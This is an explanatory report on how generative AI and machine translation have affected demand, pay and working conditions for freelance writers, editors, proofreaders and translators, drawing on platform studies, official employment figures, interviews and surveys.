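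Translation buyers are often less able to judge quality, because they commonly order translations into languages they can't read. Some use automatic quality scores instead. Ferstler and colleagues tested three widely used scoring methods, one of which uses an AI model as the judge, on the same passages their readers had compared. All three favoured the machine translations. A publisher that relied on such scores would wrongly conclude that the machine translations were better, and would choose them even if human translation cost nothing extra.

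The client could hire a native speaker to compare samples, but a careful comparison takes time, as it did for the graders in OpenAI's GDPval tests. If a reviewer charges 60 an hour, a one-hour check uses up more than half of the 115 that the client would save by using the machine. Checking one sample and trusting the supplier afterwards is cheaper, but the client learns little from it if the quality varies from passage to passage, as it did in the AI translations.

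People who read a text but didn't buy it have few ways to complain. A patient who struggles with a leaflet may blame the illness or the doctor, and an employee who misreads a translated safety notice may not know that a better translation exists. The buyer then sees no sign of a problem and keeps ordering.

### Damage that shows only later

Some losses appear long after the buyer has accepted the text. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of the book market, the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, in 2026 after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. The loss came from the book's origin and fell on the publisher, not the readers, so a blind test of the prose would not have measured it. A large publisher can have a strong reason to insist on a human author even if its customers would not pay more for one.

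Other late damage comes from rare failures, which buyers learn about slowly. Suppose the qualities of 0.95 and 0.85 mean that 5% of the person's texts and 15% of the machine's eventually cause serious trouble, such as a contract clause that fails in a dispute. A client who orders ten texts from each has about a one in five chance of seeing no trouble from the machine (0.85¹⁰ = 0.20) and a two in five chance of seeing some from the person. The client would need roughly 140 texts from each source to tell the two failure rates apart with reasonable confidence.

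A company that publishes thousands of help pages can run that comparison and correct its mistake. A small business that orders four contracts a year has too few to compare, so it may stay with the worse supplier because nothing has gone wrong yet, or drop the better one after one piece of bad luck. For such clients the text is close to a credence good, even though every failure eventually becomes visible.

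Some of the loss in quality may also never affect individual buyers. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* describes an experiment from the early years of these tools. Writers who could ask a model for ideas produced very short stories that readers rated as more novel and more useful on average, but the stories were more alike. A magazine that accepts one of these stories gets a better story. Only people who read many magazines would notice the similarity, and they could not trace it to any one purchase.

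## Writing and editing: what happened to the work

Since late 2022, anyone has been able to have a chatbot draft a blog post or product description for almost nothing. Records from online freelance marketplaces show fairly clearly how clients responded. It is harder to say what happened to staff writers, because the media business was already changing for other reasons, or to editors, because several of the main studies count them together with writers.

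### Why freelance platforms show effects early

Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives several reasons why the effects of AI appear first on platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Contracts are short, most jobs have a clear deliverable, and the platform publishes each freelancer's work history and earnings. A client who decides to use ChatGPT doesn't post the next job. An employer with a staff writer has a contract to honour, and the writer also answers emails, attends meetings and deals with clients, which the chatbot doesn't do.

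In the terms that Garicano and his co-authors use, the client on a platform has already split the bundle by cutting one piece of work out of a larger project and writing a brief for it, which a chatbot can also use. The effects on platform work are therefore a good early warning, but they are probably larger than the effects will be on people with broader jobs. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) adds that on-demand, short-term jobs are especially vulnerable to any swing in demand.

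*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) points out that studies of platforms do not observe the firms that post the jobs. When a company stops ordering articles, researchers can't see whether it switched to AI, gave the work to an employee or ran out of money. They try to get around this with a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares demand for work that ChatGPT could do with demand for work it could not, before and after its release. If the two moved in parallel before the release and diverged afterward, ChatGPT probably caused the divergence.

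### The first months after ChatGPT

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared those who offered writing, copy-editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the comparison group.

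The 2% figure probably understates the loss. Hui and colleagues converted the number of jobs to a scale similar to a logarithm, then averaged over every freelancer and every month, including the many months in which a freelancer started no job. A 2% change on that scale is not a 2% change in the number of jobs. The paper's separate results for the two parts of the change give a better idea. The chance of starting at least one job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and freelancers who did find work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these leave 0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86 of the original number of jobs, a fall of roughly 14%. The earnings figure comes from the same kind of scale.

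Two checks make it less likely that the fall was a coincidence. The result held when Hui and colleagues compared the affected freelancers with themselves in the same months of the previous year, which rules out a seasonal dip. They also looked at designers and illustrators after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. On the same scale, these freelancers' jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2%, although the tools, dates and people were different.

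Hui and colleagues measured quality by past earnings, hourly rate, client reviews and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, among other things, and found that none of these protected freelancers from the fall. There were signs that the most successful lost more. In a summary for Brookings, the same researchers present this as an established finding, but many of the differences in the paper are not statistically significant. One possible reason the best may have lost more is that AI helped weaker freelancers produce work close to theirs. Another is that the best freelancers kept charging more, which made them the easiest to replace with nearly free AI. A third, suggested by the reader experiments, is that many clients could not see what they had been paying extra for.

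The study probably understates the damage. It covers only freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so it leaves out anyone who had given up and closed their account. Its comparison group also included data entry workers, whose occupation was among the most exposed to AI in Anthropic's later figures.

In another early study, *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted the jobs that clients advertised rather than the jobs that freelancers won. They found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% compared with posts for jobs that relied on manual skills. With fewer posts to bid for, freelancers faced more competition.

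### Short jobs and standard texts

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) divided the market much more finely. They sorted more than three million postings from a large platform, dated January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 clusters by the skills clients asked for, and used GPT-4o to help label each cluster. A cluster was *substitutable* if someone with no expertise could use a language model to do the work about as well as an expert, and *complementary* if only an expert could use the model well, but would save at least half the time. The remaining clusters were *unaffected*. Only 12 clusters were substitutable, and nearly all of them involved writing, proofreading or translation.

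Postings in the substitutable clusters fell by 25% relative to the unaffected ones, mostly because the unaffected clusters grew as the platform expanded. Postings in the substitutable clusters themselves fell by 7%. The unaffected clusters included graphic design because ChatGPT could not draw when it came out, but Hui and colleagues found that image generators had already reduced demand for designers. The gap between work that AI could do and work that it could not was therefore probably wider than 25%.

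Clients say in each posting how long they expect the job to last, and short jobs fell the most. The table converts the paper's estimates for substitutable work into percentages.

| Expected length of the job | Change in postings relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% |

Only the first of these figures is statistically significant. The estimates for longer jobs are too uncertain to show whether those jobs were safe or just fell by less. The pattern fits the theory of bundles, since a client who hires a writer for six months usually wants someone who will learn the business and take on whatever comes up. But a long job may just be a large one, such as 200 product descriptions, which a chatbot can split up as easily as a short one.

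Postings fell most in the clusters for highly standardised texts, by 59% for "About Us" pages and 52% for real-estate writing. Models have been trained on enormous numbers of both. The client also knows the facts and can check the result in a minute, so there is little need for tacit knowledge or for anyone to take responsibility.

Experience gave no more protection here than on Upwork. Among substitutable jobs, postings offering higher pay for experienced workers fell by about 26%, and those open to low-paid beginners fell by about 17%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, and demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%, but a copywriter can't move into either job quickly.

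The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that writing and translation on online platforms generally fell by 20–50%. The study of the 116 clusters reports the same range, but it shares two authors with the review, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

### Three years later

These studies end in 2023, when the best models were far weaker than they are now. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts up to March 2026. The study covers every kind of work on the platform, not just writing, and ranks each kind by the share of its tasks that a person could do in half the time with only a chatbot (the E1 class from the Eloundou study).

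Contracts in the most exposed category, translation, fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed work after ChatGPT's release. In the last year of the data, April 2025 to March 2026, the gap was 9.6% and still widening more than three years after the release. These figures come from a logarithmic scale that counts many periods without any work, so the proportional loss was probably larger.

Siddiq and Zhang also studied how clients chose freelancers. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that used freelancers' self-descriptions, credentials, platform reputation and prices to predict how many contracts each would win, and calculated how much each factor contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while that of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year the changes were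 10.1% and 1.8%.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, because the contributions add up to predicted demand, and demand fell. That doesn't explain why price became more important. Clients might have begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality, or they might have begun to look for the cheapest person. The evidence favours the second explanation. In exposed work, more expensive freelancers lost ground to cheaper ones, by 7.9% in the last year, though the shift was not statistically significant over the whole period. Siddiq and Zhang call this *commoditisation*, meaning that buyers treat workers as interchangeable.

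So far, there is no sign that clients are coming back to better writers for exposed work after bad experiences. Siddiq and Zhang cite earlier research in which clients who had first tried cheap freelancers did move to more reputable ones when the work disappointed them. But the data follow only people who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in 2026, so we can't tell from them whether clients moved to newcomers, or whether the clients who cared most about quality left the platform, perhaps to work directly with a few trusted writers.

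### What people ask ChatGPT for and what they still pay for

Chin and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT conversations with Upwork postings, found that postings for content writing (blogs, articles, scripts and similar texts) fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork postings overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Over the following year, content writing's share of all postings fell by 0.57 percentage points to 1.27%, a relative decline of about 30%. In the same period, content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample.

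Content writing is one of 43 categories of work, out of 63, that fit a pattern of people using ChatGPT instead of freelancers. Of the 20 that did not fit, six gained share on Upwork despite relatively heavy ChatGPT use, and 14 lost share despite relatively light use. If ChatGPT use made no difference, roughly half the categories would fit by chance, so 43 is good evidence of a link, though there are many exceptions.

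Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is descriptive. They did not match individual clients to ChatGPT accounts, so they can't show that a company that stopped ordering articles was now generating them with ChatGPT. The conversations come from personal consumer accounts and include private uses, such as a wedding speech that nobody would have paid a freelancer to write. The decline could also have another cause. For example, if fewer readers reached company blogs through search engines, companies would commission fewer posts even if nobody used AI to write them.

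Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, and both companies would rather report that AI creates work for freelancers than that it replaces them. The figure for content writing is more credible because it suits neither company particularly well.

The report also suggests that writing with AI has not become much of a separate occupation. Among AI-related postings, the share of tasks that involved producing AI-generated text fell between 2023 and 2025, while the shares for video production and marketing automation rose. Clients who are satisfied with AI text can produce it themselves.

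### Staff jobs in American media

Employment figures for staff writers are much harder to interpret. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculates that the United States lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative industries over the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought losses of similar depth and length, and there is no general recession now. Written publishing lost more than 70,000 of these jobs, and film and sound recording lost nearly half.

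Politano has good reason to question how much of the job loss AI caused. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades, so part of the loss in publishing continues an old trend. Hollywood has been consolidating, companies have moved production abroad, and audiences have turned from traditional media to creators on social media. Companies also say little about their use of AI, because they fear a public backlash and need human authorship to protect their copyrights.

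Politano thinks the best evidence for AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while live entertainment is still growing. AI could explain this, since it can write an article but can't play a concert. But the other explanations fit almost as well. Social media takes more readers from magazines and viewers from television than it takes audiences from concert halls.

The timing could help to separate these causes. Politano finds that broadcasting, streaming and graphic design were fairly stable until recently, so their losses are a break with the past, unlike those in publishing. The figures are therefore weaker evidence for writers than for designers. They also count people by industry, not occupation, so the 70,000 jobs lost in publishing include those of advertising sales staff and accountants, but not those of copywriters dismissed by banks or software companies.

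The freelance studies are stronger evidence that AI caused some of the loss, because they compare writers with other people on the same platform at the same time. But their estimates don't necessarily apply to staff jobs. A magazine that no longer pays for short product reviews may keep the editor who commissioned them, and a newspaper may close even if nobody there used a chatbot.

### Editing: three kinds of work

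Editors do several jobs that AI affects differently. A *developmental editor* works on the whole text and advises the author on what to argue, what to cut and which chapter should come first. A *copy-editor* goes through it line by line, correcting grammar, removing inconsistencies, applying the publisher's style and asking the author about doubtful facts. A *proofreader* checks the final pages for remaining mistakes.

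Copy-editing depends most on codified knowledge. Dictionaries and style guides record most of the rules, and published books provide millions of examples of the finished product. Hui and colleagues chose copy-editing as one of the affected services partly because anyone can paste a text into ChatGPT and judge the result immediately. But the client can immediately judge only whether the text reads more smoothly, and has to compare it with the original to check that the meaning hasn't changed. If a chatbot changes "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" in an article about a drug, the sentence is crisper but no longer accurate. The article's author will probably notice, but a marketing department that bought the article may not. A chatbot is therefore a better substitute for a copy-editor when the author reads every change.

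Proofreading comes last, so no later step will catch what the proofreader misses. Most of these mistakes are harmless, but the order still matters when a publisher decides which checks to automate. Suppose a copy-editor catches 90% of the 400 errors in a manuscript, and a proofreader catches 80% of the remaining 40, so the book goes to print with 8. If an AI tool that catches 85% replaces the copy-editor, 60 errors reach the proofreader and 12 reach the reader. If a second run of the same tool also replaces the proofreader, and it misses the same errors again, up to 60 reach the reader. Replacing the copy-editor adds 4 errors to the printed book, and replacing the proofreader as well adds up to 48 more. A publisher that cares about errors would therefore do better to replace only one of the two, although the one who stays will have more to correct.

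The available figures on editing mostly concern the last two kinds. Hui and colleagues measured an average fall in jobs across writers, copy-editors and proofreaders, which doesn't show whether editors did better or worse than writers. Teutloff and colleagues put proofreading among the 12 substitutable clusters, based on researchers' and a language model's judgement of what ChatGPT could do rather than a measurement of how well it proofreads.

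Chin and colleagues list the 15 categories whose share of Upwork postings rose the most between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and the 15 whose share fell the most. Editing and proofreading, which they treat as a separate category, is on neither list, so its share can't have risen by more than about 0.04 percentage points or fallen by more than about 0.09. The category may be small enough, though, for a fall of 0.09 points to be a serious loss.

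Broady and her co-authors found that, in official statistics, the number of American proofreaders fell by a third between 2019 and 2024, while the number of technical writers rose. Language models can explain only part of that fall, because proofreaders were already losing work before ChatGPT existed, as newspapers and magazines shrank and spelling checkers improved. The contrast with technical writers still makes sense, because they have to find out from engineers how a product works before writing anything, whereas proofreaders receive a finished text.

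None of these figures covers developmental editors separately, so any estimate of how they have fared has to rest on what the work requires. Several features of the work should protect it. The author usually can't name the problem, and models did worst in Maloo's tests in that situation. The editor has to read the whole book with particular readers in mind, and often has to persuade an anxious author to drop a favourite chapter. These tasks are hard to separate, because the advice depends on knowing what the author is trying to do and how much change they will accept.

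But developmental editors may lose work to models that edit less well than they do. Many authors could never afford an editor, and some who could will now decide that a chatbot's comments on their structure are good enough. The study of the book market found that AI text reduced what human-written novels earned at launch in most genres. If that continues, self-published novelists, who pay for their own editing, will have less to spend on it.

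### Paid to correct a machine's draft

Clients who generate drafts with AI often can't use them as they are. Some then hire a freelancer to fix the draft, so a writer who has lost a commission may be offered a repair job instead. Two papers from 2026 draw on interviews with freelancers about this work.

In *From Producing to Validating*, an interview study still in progress, Rajpal (2026) reports that clients now use AI directly for routine work. They learn to recognise the signs of machine writing, complain about them, and pay freelancers less to correct the text than they used to pay for original work. Translators went through the same change earlier, when post-editing of machine translation spread. Rajpal also cites research in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they thought it had taken less effort.

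The other paper, *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026), draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025, nine of them in marketing and writing. A marketing freelancer, Israt Jahan, described clients who offered less than she asked and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can push the price down this way without using AI, or even being right about what it can do. A software developer said that clients often build 60–70% of a project with AI tools and then get stuck, and that finishing it takes someone fairly senior. In such cases the client does the easier part with AI and pays a person only for the smaller, harder remainder.

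Most of the 30 participants were students, and only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews show how prices can fall but not how often they do. Rajpal's paper uses the interviews to support an argument and gives no figures for pay.

Lower pay per text doesn't necessarily mean lower pay per hour. Suppose a copywriter charged $300 for an article that took ten hours, or $30 an hour. The client now generates a draft and offers $120 to have it corrected. The copywriter earns more per hour than before if the correction takes less than four hours, and less if it takes longer. Rajpal worries that fluent but inaccurate text takes a long time to correct, because the errors don't stand out and the freelancer has to check every claim. A clumsy but accurate draft would be much quicker to correct.

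Although the hourly rate is higher, the copywriter now earns $180 less from the article and has seven hours to fill. To earn $300 again, they would need 2.5 such jobs for every article they used to write. The client's price has fallen from $300 to $120, so orders would grow that much only if the elasticity of demand were 1. The copywriter would then be better off, earning the same money in 7.5 hours instead of ten. With an elasticity of 0.5, orders would rise only to about 1.6 times their previous level, and the copywriter would earn about $190.

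These calculations assume that every client who generates a draft pays someone to correct it, but the Upwork figures suggest that many don't. Clients might list correction jobs under content writing, whose net decline already includes them, or under editing and proofreading. Content writing's share of Upwork postings fell by 0.57 percentage points in a year, while the share for editing and proofreading rose by 0.04 at most. Correction jobs on Upwork have therefore not come close to replacing the lost writing jobs in number. Some of the correction work may have gone to other categories, or to freelancers whom clients already knew and hired directly.

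Earlier Upwork research cited by Chin and colleagues is more hopeful. It found growing demand for complex services that involve supervising, reviewing and correcting AI output, while simple jobs running an AI tool became more common but paid less. In Chin and colleagues' own data, AI-related postings, which include requests to improve AI output, had hourly rates only about 1.5% higher than other work of the same type and month, though freelancers hired by the hour for these jobs worked about 41% more hours in the first three months. But the postings also include chatbot development and video production, so these numbers are weak evidence of what a writer earns for repairing an article.

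Some journalists are taking paid work training AI models, at least one of them for Meta, according to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026). How long this work lasts depends on how much more training the models need from journalists.

Rajpal expects correction work to shrink too, because better models leave less to correct. Rajpal calls this work a trap because freelancers learn mostly by doing paid work. A writer who spends years removing errors from machine drafts will not have practised writing, and will have little to offer when clients no longer need the corrections. The argument is plausible for people whose working hours are their only training, but working with AI text does not always erode skill. In the study of customer support, agents who had used an AI assistant kept some of their gains when the software failed. The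 readers who were best at recognising AI text had learned to do so without training, by using AI tools for writing and editing.

Whether the same is true of writers probably depends on what the client leaves them to do. Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer whom Hasan interviewed, said that clients now send her AI-generated ideas, which she has to redo in her own way. She is still doing design work and presumably getting better at it. A writer who is asked to make a finished article sound less like a machine has far less room to practise, and is doing the part of the job that the next model is most likely to make unnecessary.

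## Translation: what happened to the work

Translators have competed with usable machine output for longer than writers, lawyers or programmers have. Google released its Translate app in 2010, and neural systems, which learn to translate from examples, spread from 2016. By the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, clients had had access to free rough translations for more than a decade. That is long enough to ask whether the occupation shrank, or grew but more slowly than it would have without machine translation.

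### The jobs that never appeared

Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) studied the effect of Google Translate on translators' employment in 695 local labour markets in the United States. The app was available everywhere, but people used it more in some areas than in others. Translators' employment did worse in the areas where people used it more.

A comparison like this can mislead because a city that is losing its export trade may need fewer translators and also have more people looking for a free tool. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but has no other connection with translators' jobs. They counted only the differences in use that this variable explains as evidence. They also ran placebo tests, checking for an effect where the app should have none. Both checks supported the result, although the first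 depends on the assumption that the instrument has no other connection with the jobs.

They also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for knowledge of Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, so it affected people outside the profession who use a language as part of their jobs.

In a summary for Convoco, Frey estimates that machine translation eliminated about 28,000 translating and interpreting jobs between 2010 and 2023, mostly because employers created fewer jobs, not because they dismissed people. The official count for 2023, including self-employed people, was 78,300 jobs, according to the trade news site Slator. If Frey's figure is on the same basis, the occupation was about a quarter smaller than the roughly 106,000 jobs it would have had without machine translation.

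Nobody can observe those 106,000 jobs, and the government's forecasters did not expect so many. In 2017 they predicted that employment would rise from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026, as Slator reported at the time. The latest count is 73,900 for 2025, so less than half of the predicted growth had arrived with a year to go. The forecast is an imperfect comparison, though, because machine translation was already spreading when the forecasters made it.

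The OECD's *Not lost in translation* tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, summed up the findings in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) and reported that translation apps had not cut the number of postings. This may be true without contradicting Llanos-Paredes and Frey, because slower growth is easy to miss when a count of postings cannot show how many more there would have been without the apps.

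Translation work fell earlier in freelance markets. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* compares translation jobs on a large platform before and after Google introduced its neural system. Jobs fell considerably in the languages the system covered, with larger falls for standardised texts than for creative ones. In their review of the research, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study of Google Translate's effect on online translators. The translators' prices hardly changed, but their earnings fell because they got less work.

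### What the official American figures show

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that growth in the number of American interpreters and translators nearly stopped around 2010, and that the number has fallen markedly in the last five years. Their share of all American employment is now almost 20% below its peak.

The BLS's annual survey of employers counts interpreters and translators together and leaves out the self-employed. WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary* lists the results.

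| May | Employed interpreters and translators |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 49,650 |
| 2018 | 57,140 |
| 2019 | 58,870 |
| 2020 | 56,920 |
| 2021 | 52,170 |
| 2022 | 52,160 |
| 2023 | 51,560 |
| 2024 | 53,360 |
| 2025 | 52,060 |

These figures support the decline but not all of the newspaper's timing. The number of employees rose by 15% in the three years to May 2018, which is not slow growth. It then fell by 11% between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and has been roughly flat since. The pandemic probably caused much of the fall, because it closed the conferences, schools and courtrooms where interpreters work. But the jobs did not come back, as one would expect if some clients had meanwhile found a cheaper substitute. Because the total workforce has grown, the occupation's share of it has fallen by more than the number of jobs has.

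ChatGPT has had no visible effect on this series, but it may have affected the self-employed, whom the series omits. The wider official count, which includes them, fell from 78,300 in 2023 to 73,900 in 2025. Self-employed people made up 32% of the count in 2023 and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, 28% in 2025. Their number therefore fell from about 25,100 to 20,700, or 17%, which accounts for practically the whole decline. The 17% is rough because both shares are rounded and estimates of self-employment are imprecise. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if clients cut outside work before they cut staff.

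The newspaper also reports that typical pay for translators is now consistently below the average for the whole economy, for the first time. This is true of the mean. Interpreters and translators earned an average of $66,360 in May 2025, against $69,770 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). But a few very high earners pull up the national mean. The median staff interpreter or translator earned $60,170, 18% more than the median worker, who earned $50,980. In 2016 the gap was 25%.

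All these numbers combine translators and interpreters, whose work machines affect differently. If employers hired more hospital interpreters while cutting document translators, the total might not change.

### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, matched translators on a large freelance platform with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and client ratings but whose work ChatGPT could hardly do. Between the six months from May 2022 and the first ten months of 2023, the translators' monthly jobs fell by 9.0% and their earnings by 29.7% relative to the designers.

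The direction of these results is more reliable than the size, because the percentages come from a logarithmic scale, as in the Upwork study of writers and editors, and in about four-fifths of the months in the data a translator took no translation job. The losses grew after March 2023. Qiao and colleagues suggest that clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could do the work, but OpenAI also released the stronger GPT-4 that month.

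Web developers on the same platform gained work. To explain the difference, Qiao and colleagues assume that AI lowers both the cost of doing a job and the demand for people to do it. In a standard model of competing sellers, each freelancer sells more when the gap a − c widens, where a is the most that any client would pay for a freelancer's work and c is what the work costs the freelancer in time and effort. Suppose a is 100 and c is 40, so the gap is 60. A modest AI tool that cuts the cost to 25 and the top price to 95 widens the gap to 70, so freelancers do better. A stronger tool cuts the cost to 20, but clients who can now use it themselves will pay at most 65. The gap narrows to 45, and freelancers do worse.

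Qiao and colleagues call the turning point the *inflection point*. Their model implies that once an occupation has passed it, further progress in AI only hurts its workers. To check this, they estimated how the first ChatGPT and then GPT-4 affected other kinds of freelance work. Some kinds gained both times, some lost both times, and some gained and then lost, but none lost first and gained later. Two releases a few months apart provide only limited evidence, but nothing in the translators' later record suggests a recovery. New translation projects on the main platforms fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to the University of Oxford's Online Labour Index, cited by the Financial Times.

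Experienced translators on the platform were more likely to leave than newer ones, perhaps because they had better alternatives, such as their own clients, or were less willing to accept how the work was changing.

### How agencies price post-editing

Most freelance translators get their work through agencies. Many agencies now run a text through a machine first and pay a freelancer to correct the result, a task called *post-editing*. They pay less for this than for translation because they expect it to take less time.

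In the Financial Times, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, said that a large agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. At the new rate, he would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

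Suppose a translator charges $0.10 a word and translates 300 words an hour, earning $30 an hour. An agency offers $0.05 a word for post-editing, assuming the translator can correct 600 words an hour. The table shows what happens with a 6,000-word text, for which the agency pays $300.

| Words corrected per hour | Hours needed | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | $30.00 |
| 450 | 13.3 | $22.50 |
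| 300 | 20 | $15.00 |

The agency's cost is the same in every row, so any shortfall in speed reduces the translator's earnings. Palmer (2026) writes in *Beyond words*, an article on research at the University of Surrey for the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), that translators can then either work the extra hours at a loss or hurry and risk their reputation.

The savings often don't appear because a careful post-editor has to read both the original and the machine's version and compare them sentence by sentence. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that this was two or three times harder than translating. Better machines don't necessarily make this easier. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, found an AI translation that had turned the Greek letter μ, for "micro", into "milli", making the dose a thousand times too high.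 *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that she thinks the problem has grown as AI has improved, because everything now sounds legitimate.

A nonprofit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI studied 119 articles in ten language pairs and found that translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication (Colliander). Three-quarters of the corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning of the original. The translators also had to read the other 73% of the text, because nothing marked it as correct. The articles took 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours each.

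Some agencies avoid paying for that reading by comparing the text before and after post-editing and paying only for the passages the translator changed. Suppose a translator spends a minute checking each of 100 sentences and another two minutes rewriting each of 27. The work takes 154 minutes, but only 81 of them are spent on sentences the agency pays for. This method also gives translators a reason to change sentences that were fine.

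Chinese agencies have made similar cuts since 2024, according to *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). They have lowered rates by 5–15 yuan per thousand characters at a time and begun deducting repeated words from the count. Good written translation once paid 350–500 yuan per thousand characters. The usual rate is now 150–200 yuan or less, and offers of 30–40 yuan are common at the bottom of the market.

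### A harder job and a simpler one

The Financial Times argues that AI has de-skilled translation by taking over the creative work of deciding how to express a meaning in another language and leaving people the routine checking. In programming, by contrast, it mostly took over the typing and left the design. Experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse to post-edit machine translations and that less skilled people do it instead.

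Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise also predicts falling pay in such a case. But it predicts growing employment too, as happened with inventory clerks, and employment in translation has not grown. This may be partly because machines have taken over whole texts as well as the expert part of each one. The newspaper reports that some companies are now dropping the post-editor too, because they are satisfied with the machine's output.

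Other translators describe the opposite change. In Ara Balears' *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession*, a Swiss translator who works for government agencies, NGOs and companies says he now receives only the difficult texts, because clients translate the easy ones by machine. He has less work than before, but it requires more skill.

Both accounts can be true, because clients divide the work differently. Agencies that post-edit have a machine draft each text and a person check it, while clients who still hire translators use machines for easy documents and people for hard ones. A translator's pay may depend mostly on which kind of client they have. Translators can lose income even with the second kind, because difficult texts take longer and a per-word rate does not rise with difficulty unless the translator renegotiates it.

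### What translators say in surveys

The largest European survey, ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), drew 1,322 responses, including 654 from freelancers and 179 from companies. Both groups said they used machine translation in more than half of their translation work. Almost a quarter of the freelancers were considering giving up freelancing. For the first time since the survey began in 2013, the companies expected the whole language industry to shrink, not just their own business. ELIS Research warns that the answers are opinions, mostly from small firms and freelancers, and that larger international companies are suffering less.

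*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of members of the provincial translators' association. Asked whether AI was making them think of leaving the profession, 29.4% of the 197 who answered said yes and 17.8% were undecided. Most respondents had worked as translators for more than ten years. Many reported losing work to AI, and many were moving from translation to post-editing. There was no clear sign that clients came back after a bad experience with AI.

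British translators sound somewhat more settled. In a survey ITI (2026) reported in January, 66% expected to stay in the profession for at least five years, although only a quarter felt their pay was fair for their experience. Bowker and Rodrigues add that post-editing made up 23.5% of the British respondents' work on average, and that those who did more of it were less likely to consider their pay fair. But the amount of post-editing did not predict whether they planned to stay. Those considering leaving mostly blamed too little work and low rates.

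Headlines about such surveys can overstate the role of AI. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025) covers 114 members of a Belgian federation. Just over a third earned less in 2024 than in 2023, but just under a third earned more. Only one in three of those who earned less, or roughly one respondent in nine, blamed AI. About half of the members refused post-editing work, as did 57% of the French translators in a 2022 survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite, many because it was dull or paid too little.

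Worried translators may be more likely to answer surveys, which would overstate the losses, while people who have already left the profession don't answer, which understates them. Nobody can measure either bias. Together with the American figures on self-employment, the surveys are good evidence that freelancers have lost work and income, but weaker evidence of how much.

### Bulk text and marketing

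Machine translation has gone furthest in commercial text that clients order in bulk, such as product lists, internal documents and help pages. Colliander reports that John Zimmerman, who founded the nonprofit that translates Wikipedia articles, told the BBC that machine translation without a human check is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists. Errors there do little harm, and the buyer mainly needs readers to get the gist, so hiring a translator would raise the price and add little.

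Marketing text should be different, since a slogan that sounds wrong can cost sales. About half of all translation companies work in marketing, and Palmer asked these companies how clients choose. Clients usually can't judge the translations. When a company recommends a more careful service, they often suspect it of selling them something they don't need. If they can't see what the extra care adds, they choose by price. Palmer compares this to the market for lemons.

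Translation companies have responded by selling two premium services. *Localisation* adapts a text to the customs of a country, and *transcreation* rewrites it more freely to have the same effect on readers. Buyers also struggle to see what these services add, so the services bring in only a small share of the companies' income. Palmer finds that both involve largely the same tasks as ordinary translation. She argues that the new names may even do harm by suggesting that ordinary translation is mechanical and uncreative.

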